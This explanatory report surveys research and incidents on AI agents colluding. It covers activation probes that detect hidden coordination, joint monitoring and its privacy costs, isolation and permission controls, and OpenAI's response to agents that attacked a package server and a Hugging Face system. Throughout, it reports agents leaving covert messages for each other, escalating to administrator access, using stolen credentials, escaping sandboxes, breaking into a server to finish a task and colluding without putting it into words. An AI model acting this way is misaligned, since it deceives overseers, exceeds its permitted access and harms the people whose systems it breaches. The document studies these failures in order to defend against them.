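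The team tried five ways to combine the evidence from four agents. The simplest takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. If the scores are 2.1, 1.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the highest is 2.1 and the difference is 1.7, so both methods suggest collusion. With scores of 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 1.9, the highest is the same but the difference is only 0.15, probably because something affected all four agents, such as a discussion about fraud. Taking the difference cancels such shared effects, which would otherwise cause false alarms, but it would also miss a plan that involved all four agents.

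A third method feeds four summary figures, including the average and the spread of the scores, into another classifier. A fourth gives a classifier the agents' full activations, sorted by score. The last does not use the scores. It measures how similar the agents' activations are, in case a hidden exchange changes how some of them process the same conversation.

No method was best everywhere. The paper's theory suggests this is because the best test depends on how many agents collude and how strong the signs are, which a monitor doesn't know in advance.

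The researchers report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows results without any retraining for the new settings.

| Setting | AUROC of the best method |
|---|---|
| Committee votes, as in training | 1.00 on all four models |
| Blackjack with a hidden code | 0.99 to 1.00, depending on the model |
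| Six other kinds of task, such as sabotaged code reviews | 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama 3.1 70B |
| Agents that wrongly approve each other's work without instructions to collude | 0.73 (tested with a Qwen3 model) |

In the blackjack game, one agent counts cards and uses ordinary table talk to tell a partner when to raise its bets. The pair invents a new code before each game. A language model that read the table talk couldn't separate these games from honest ones. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 marked every game as collusion when told to look for suspicious behaviour. A Claude Sonnet model that had seen some examples from the committee votes caught 11 of the 20 colluding games.

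The probes' success is impressive because they were trained on a very different task. But an AUROC near 1 on 20 honest and 20 colluding games doesn't establish how often a probe would raise false alarms in everyday use. Even a probe with no false alarms in 20 honest games could have a true false-alarm rate as high as 14%.

Results on the six other tasks were less encouraging. With a threshold meant to allow 1% false alarms, the best method on the Llama model caught only 38% of the colluding runs, despite its high AUROC. Performance also varied between tasks, and the best AUROC on that model was 0.77 when agents colluded by planting false information in a shared reference library.

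The last row of the table is the most relevant to misaligned agents, because nobody told these agents to collude. Two agents checked each other's work over ten rounds, but a software fault kept them from sending enough information to check it properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent behaved in a way the researchers counted as collusion. Three of the five detection methods did no better than chance. Agents put the collusion into words in only two of the 229 rounds, so a monitor that read their explanations would have found little evidence of it.

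The probes may not have failed in this test. The researchers don't know whether the agents were colluding or just showed poor judgement, and if it was poor judgement, there may have been no collusion to detect. The better results, however, could overstate how well probes work. A probe trained on agents that received secret instructions might partly recognise the effects of those instructions, which would be absent in agents that formed their own plan. The researchers varied the scenarios and gave all the agents identical final prompts to reduce this risk.

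Most of the tests also used two colluding agents out of four. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) looks at larger groups in simulated auctions, where agents can pass internal states to each other as well as text. Its monitor combines measures of unusual internal activity with estimates of how much one agent's hidden state changes another's bids. Its average AUROC was 0.993 when all the agents ran on the same model but 0.854 when they ran on different ones. With identical models, it stayed at 0.917 or higher in markets of up to 100 bidders.

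Monitoring the largest market took little work because the monitor had to check only the routes on which the colluding bidders were scheduled to pass information, at most about 20 of the 9,900 possible routes from one bidder to another. A monitor in ordinary use would first have to find those routes, so the result is better evidence about whether a monitor can recognise a suspicious exchange than about whether it would know where to look.

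Developers have a growing reason to use evidence from models' internals, because comparing more transcripts won't recover reasoning that a model leaves out of them. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

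Anthropic's interpretability team is developing tools that translate internal activity into text, and some of the company's working monitors now build on them. These tools could be especially useful for joint monitoring, because a probe's score may show that two agents resemble known colluders, while a translation might reveal that the internal activity of both concerns the same file. But Lindsey writes that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A translation can be wrong, and comparing more agents creates more chances for an error to look like a connection.

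### The cost of reading everything

Even with every transcript available, reconstructing a joint plan takes a lot of work. METR's investigation took six days instead of the planned two and used about $400,000 of free model credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. Investigating 10,000 agents at that rate would cost about $3 million, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands for these tests.

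Routine monitoring would take much less work per transcript because it wouldn't need to explain a whole incident. A developer could give each transcript a quick score, combine the scores for related agents, and closely read only the groups that stand out. This makes the work manageable, but the initial scoring can still miss parts of a plan that look ordinary until someone compares them.

The message board was also difficult to read. It contained about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had split up to store there. The investigators pieced together about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. They then had to trace messages back to the agents that wrote and read them.

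The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them in the time available, so the investigators had to devise their own way to estimate them. Missing times are a serious problem for joint monitoring, because without reliable times it may be impossible to tell whether one agent's action prompted another's. A developer could avoid this by recording the time of each action, along with the files and accounts it involved, as the agents work.

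More reading might not have removed the uncertainty either, because the investigators had to trust much of the more than a thousand pages of analysis their AI agents produced. A joint monitor has to be accurate about many transcripts and the links between them, and a false link can be harder for a person to spot than a mistake about one agent.

### The privacy cost of linking customers

OpenAI was investigating its own agents, so it could combine their records without exposing one customer's work to another. A provider that linked transcripts across customers would learn things that neither customer had chosen to reveal. If agents at two companies began to open the same contracts, for example, the provider could infer that a merger was planned.

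Ghanem's detector can work with stored summaries of each agent's activity, so the provider might not need to keep full transcripts. But summaries can be sensitive too. A record that a company's agent contacted a bankruptcy lawyer's agent 40 times in a week suggests that the company is in financial trouble. The stable identifiers that help a detector track an agent across sessions would also let the provider track the customer.

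When no single provider holds all the records, Ghanem suggests that companies could give one another limited, audited access to their models' activations. This might let a probe run without any company handing over its whole model. The companies would still have to agree on who controls the probe and what happens after an alarm.

False alarms further reduce privacy, since a person may have to read confidential records to find out whether an alarm is real. Suppose a provider monitors 10,000 groups of 64 agents from different customers, and one group is carrying out a plan. With the scores from the start of this section and a 1% false alarm rate, the provider has a 95% chance of flagging that group but will also flag about 100 innocent ones. A 0.1% rate would reduce this to about ten innocent groups but lower the chance of catching the real plan to 82%.

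## What makes unwanted coordination harder to begin with?

Developers can try to prevent joint plans from starting, so that monitors have fewer to find. They can remove the places where agents leave messages for one another, limit what the agents can do together, or train them to be less willing to join in. Much of this is ordinary computer security, but few of the measures have been tested in published work against agents that are trying to cooperate.

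### Places to leave messages

With separate credentials, each agent logs in to a service under its own name and can open only its own files. An isolated workspace goes further and gives each agent its own copy of the files and software it needs. Both measures aim to keep anything one agent writes from reaching another.

OpenAI tested part of this idea by accident. When it rebuilt its package server on July 5 and 6, it also removed the shared login from new research runs and restricted the requests that agents could make. On July 8, the day after testing resumed, agents had a new message board. They had previously written notes in files, but now they wrote messages in the names of folders they created. Removing the login had closed one way of writing to the server, but the agents still shared it.

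OpenAI had trained these agents while the first board existed, so other agents might not have looked as hard for a replacement. Still, any service can carry messages if it stores what one agent does and lets another see it. A read-only copy of the software packages would be safer. OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services its agents share.

The payroll firm can't isolate its agents completely because they all work on the same code. It could give each agent a private copy for everyday work and have a monitor read the changes when they enter the shared version. Agents could still hide messages in those changes, but the firm would have fewer places to check.

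Isolation can also give agents a reason to misbehave. On May 8, OpenAI asked an agent without internet access to complete a spreadsheet using documents stored online. The agent tried to break into the package server to reach the documents. It failed, but left a file on the server. A developer that tightens network limits should therefore check that its agents can still complete their tasks.

### What small steps can achieve

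Narrow permissions give each agent only the access its job requires. In the earlier archive folder example, the payroll firm's bank details would stay private if the second agent had no permission to unlock the folder, even if nobody noticed the connection between the agents' actions.

Permissions that are safe for each agent may be unsafe for the group. Suppose a theft requires reading the bank details, opening a network connection and approving a code change. If three agents each have a different one of these permissions, they can carry out the theft together but not alone. The plan is more fragile because it needs three willing agents instead of one, as Drexler argues about plans that depend on many different systems. To rule out the theft, a firm would have to withhold at least one of the permissions from every agent, for example by having a person approve all new network connections.

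Security teams have long used narrow permissions against human intruders, and OpenAI says they are as vital as ever. Their effect on colluding agents is less certain. In June, agents used a flaw in the package server to turn ordinary access into administrator rights, so the permissions OpenAI had set no longer limited them. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each security goal because it assumes agents will get past some of them.

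### Official channels and agent identities

Agents that work together need some way to communicate. If the payroll firm provides a chat channel and logs everything in it, a note left for another agent in a test file will look odd. But people may notice an odd message and still let the agents continue. OpenAI never meant its package server to carry messages, and staff who noticed them in May and June did not stop the runs. OpenAI also suspects that training agents to use its official collaboration tool taught them to improvise their own channels. Providing a logged channel is a reasonable proposal, but it hasn't been tested directly.

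Giving each agent its own identity would help a monitor link records. If many agents use the same login, a server's log shows that one of them left a message but not which one. With individual identities, investigators could look up the writer, find everything else it did and cut off its access. METR had to match messages to transcripts to work out which agent wrote them.

Identities are much less useful if agents can borrow or invent them. Agents created two administrator accounts on the package server in June, and in July they used login credentials belonging to real Hugging Face users. A log that relied on those credentials would identify the wrong party. Tying an identity to the sandbox in which an agent runs would be safer, since the agent can't pass its sandbox to another agent as it can a password. This too is a proposal, and developers would still have to protect the system that issues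 the identities.

### Less willingness to follow

Training could make agents less likely to join in unwanted coordination when they find one another. OpenAI plans to expand its training for situations with several agents to help agents withstand manipulation through unverified channels. Some related results are encouraging. A short warning made agents almost immune to self-spreading ideas, and Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed the rule against sharing answers on a wiki. But neither experiment tested whether training stops agents from following others into useful misconduct.

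Agents also have to know when to believe each other. Anthropic tested this with a listener agent that made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout sometimes lied, but the reports overlapped, so the listener could notice contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's routing accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

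More suspicion would have helped the Sonnet models here. But it could hurt in Anthropic's group decisions, where one agent held the crucial fact and the others had to believe that agent over the apparent consensus. An agent that distrusted every message would be hard to recruit but also hard to work with. Anthropic points out that people trust selectively, with help from reputations, courts and peer review, and that agents don't yet have equivalents.

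Punishing misconduct during training also risks pushing agents to hide it. OpenAI intends to use reward models, which score an agent's behaviour, more widely to discourage misconduct. Anderson warns that adding an AI grader won't be enough if the misconduct still earns a high reward, because agents will be under pressure to do it more subtly or to collude in hiding it. It would be better to remove the reward as well, by fixing tasks that can't be solved honestly.

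### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI's August report sets out a plan under four headings. It lists many items under "Changes made", but describes some of them as still in progress.

| Part of the plan | In place in August, according to OpenAI | Still under way |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Stronger sandboxes and two layers of network isolation for high-risk work | Safer shared services, automated attacks to find weaknesses, and a tool to stop tests quickly |
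| Monitoring | Chain-of-thought monitoring of training, tests and internal coding for frontier models, with a round-the-clock alert for the worst cases | Coverage of every task that involves tools, and automatic shutdown if staff don't respond |
| Alignment | Wider use of existing training methods | More training for groups of agents, and set points at which staff must intervene |
| Incident response | A general plan for safety incidents | Clear triggers for action, including unauthorised coordination, and clear authority to pause work |

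One of the most useful changes is that OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In June, the on-call staff did not pause the activity.

By autumn, OpenAI was reporting progress on monitoring. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review that the company now monitored all its training runs, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). In November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI said that it monitored all internal uses involving tools, which had still been a goal in August. That announcement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, also covers sandboxes, alignment testing and incident response.

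In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new ones. A similar outside test at Anthropic in March had also found weaknesses. Such tests are meant to find weaknesses, but the results are a reason not to treat wide coverage as proof that a monitor will catch a determined agent.

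Containment has a worse record. Chen attributed the known escapes to one cluster in May and June, involving a few models and testing procedures that OpenAI had since dropped. But Newsroom America describes a report, published on the day of the interview, about agents that had got onto the internet after OpenAI took its preventive measures. Chen's explanation does not easily account for that escape. OpenAI had paused training of its latest models a few days earlier and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

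The new monitoring also adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Chen said OpenAI had moved 5% to 10% of its computing resources from training to safety.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, approves of parts of the plan but objects that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly prosaic. He has a point, since much of the security work would look the same if the intruders had been human. The alignment work deals more directly with why agents joined the attack, but there is less public evidence about its progress.

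### The hundredfold result

In OpenAI's preliminary experiments on ExploitGym, the rate of attacks on systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of an OpenAI product, instead of the lighter instructions used in research. The product is ChatGPT in one passage of OpenAI's report and Codex, the company's coding tool, in another.

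The result suggests that misbehaviour depends heavily on how developers set up an agent. Production instructions encourage agents to stay within bounds and are easy to add. But OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the software, and a test built on ExploitGym can't show that the same drop would occur in ordinary office work or over months of use.

The test also counts attacks on infrastructure, which are different from coordination. Agents built the first message board without breaking into anything, so a model could score well on this test and still leave notes for other agents.

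A low attack rate is also less reassuring when many agents are running. Suppose 5% of agents attack other systems in the research setting and 0.05% do so with production instructions. Among 1,000 agents acting independently under production instructions, the chance that at least one attacks is still about 39%. Among 10,000, it is over 99%. A single attacker is enough to start a group attack if the other agents would follow it.

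Developers will also keep testing models without production safeguards to measure their full abilities. Those tests need sandboxes that contain the agent even when its instructions do little to restrain it.

### What cooperation is worth

Keeping agents apart altogether would be safest, but it would give up useful work. Anthropic compared collaborating and independent agents in a search for security flaws in open-source software. It gave 45 agents running on Claude Mythos Preview a simulated computer each, a shared forum and the same instructions, and let them search 15 projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and real. They found 266 such flaws, while independent agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21.

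The gap is weak evidence about efficiency. The coordinated group processed 27 million tokens, about four times the independent agents' 6.5 million. It could also search anywhere, and roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core code that Anthropic had assigned to the independent agents. The group used about 100,000 tokens per flaw, compared with about 310,000 for the independent agents. If we count only flaws in the core code, the group's figure rises to about 200,000, which still includes the tokens it spent searching elsewhere. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on that code.

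The better argument for cooperation is that the two methods found different flaws. Only 12 appeared in both sets, so a company that ran only independent agents would have missed 254 of the flaws the group found. Some agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects this approach to outperform uncoordinated searching in future.

Isolating agents may prevent more useful work as models improve at teamwork. When Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a game, older models kept making conflicting changes and then abandoning them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided the problem by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files extensively and still got most of its changes accepted. Separate workspaces would therefore have little effect on agents that already work separately, but would keep Sonnet 5 from doing much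 of what it does well. All the models built poor games, so better coordination had not yet produced a better result.

### Remedies that pull against each other

A group of agents can go wrong by colluding, by fighting, or by getting in each other's way without meaning to. Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that a remedy for one of these problems can make another worse.

Training agents to help one another should reduce conflict and wasted effort. But agents that readily accept work from a group may abandon their own task for the group's, as many did at OpenAI. If training also rewards short messages, agents may develop ways of communicating that are harder to monitor.

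Agents that learn through competition to resist exploitation by rivals may be harder to recruit into a plan, but they may also hold on to their current goal when a person tries to correct them. Anderson also sees risks in a mixed approach, where agents share a task but each earns a reward for its own contribution. These agents have reason to claim credit for work they didn't do or to hide their methods from the others, which would give a monitor less reliable records to compare.

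The same conflict affects the design of agents' workplaces. When Anthropic's agents flooded a job queue with millions of requests, they had no other way to coordinate. Anthropic suggests that a central forum could help by letting agents agree on rules for sharing the system, but agents could also use it to organise cheating. A developer could provide a forum and monitor it closely, though this brings back the burden of reading everything.

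Anderson's examples are real, including the cartels that Claude formed in a simulated business contest. His wider account of how the different kinds of training interact is still mostly an argument, and he says researchers are far from knowing how to balance these aims.

### Rules for a shared environment

Even a developer that balanced them well would control only its own agents. Bariach and Law argue that safety also depends on the environment in which agents meet. They imagine 100 fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten carry on and return with a catch. If nobody penalises those ten, more boats will ignore the next warning. Well-behaved agents could face the same pressure from rivals with different values or none. Bariach and Law still consider training safe models essential, but want equal effort to go into the conditions and incentives under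 which agents interact.

*Institutional AI* (2026) proposes something similar in more detail, with explicit rules, monitoring while agents work, rewards and sanctions, and assigned enforcement roles. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) start with the example of marketing agents that post misleading content because they compete for attention. They use human norms and the mechanisms that enforce them as a model for shaping how such agents behave.

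Sanctions may work differently on agents than on people. A fishing captain who loses a licence can lose years of income, but an instance may exist for only a few hours. Some agents at OpenAI gave up their own chance of success because they thought they had already failed, so a further penalty would hardly have deterred them. Sanctions might work better if they fell on the company that runs the agent or influenced how the developer trains the next model.

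Someone would also need the authority to impose it. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes between platforms. He would prefer several institutions with different powers, as in ordinary markets. Such an institution might be the only body able to see both sides of collusion between agents on different platforms. These are mostly proposals about markets that are only beginning to form, and they don't help much with copies of a model working inside one developer's lab.

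### Finding out why it happened

Preventive measures are unlikely to work if the developer has misunderstood the cause of the problem. METR therefore wants developers to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against people's intentions, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. It also wants outside researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them closely, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had already documented 44 such incidents in a May 2026 report on agents inside four large developers.

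Investigators would ask what motivated the agents, whether instances colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training and judge whether the developer's planned remedy would address it. To do this, they would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also train a version of the model without some of its training data and see whether the behaviour disappeared. This could test OpenAI's belief that agents learned to improvise channels from its collaboration tool.

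METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was a much smaller version of this. Its investigators had six days, and METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months. They learned a lot about the agents' motives but could not trace those motives through training. OpenAI did examine its training runs, but that investigation was not independent.

Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, want a federal body that could compel companies to provide documents and testimony, and that could work with groups such as METR. They know of no one who had examined the incident without OpenAI's consent. Unlike METR, a body with legal powers could choose its own questions and dates.
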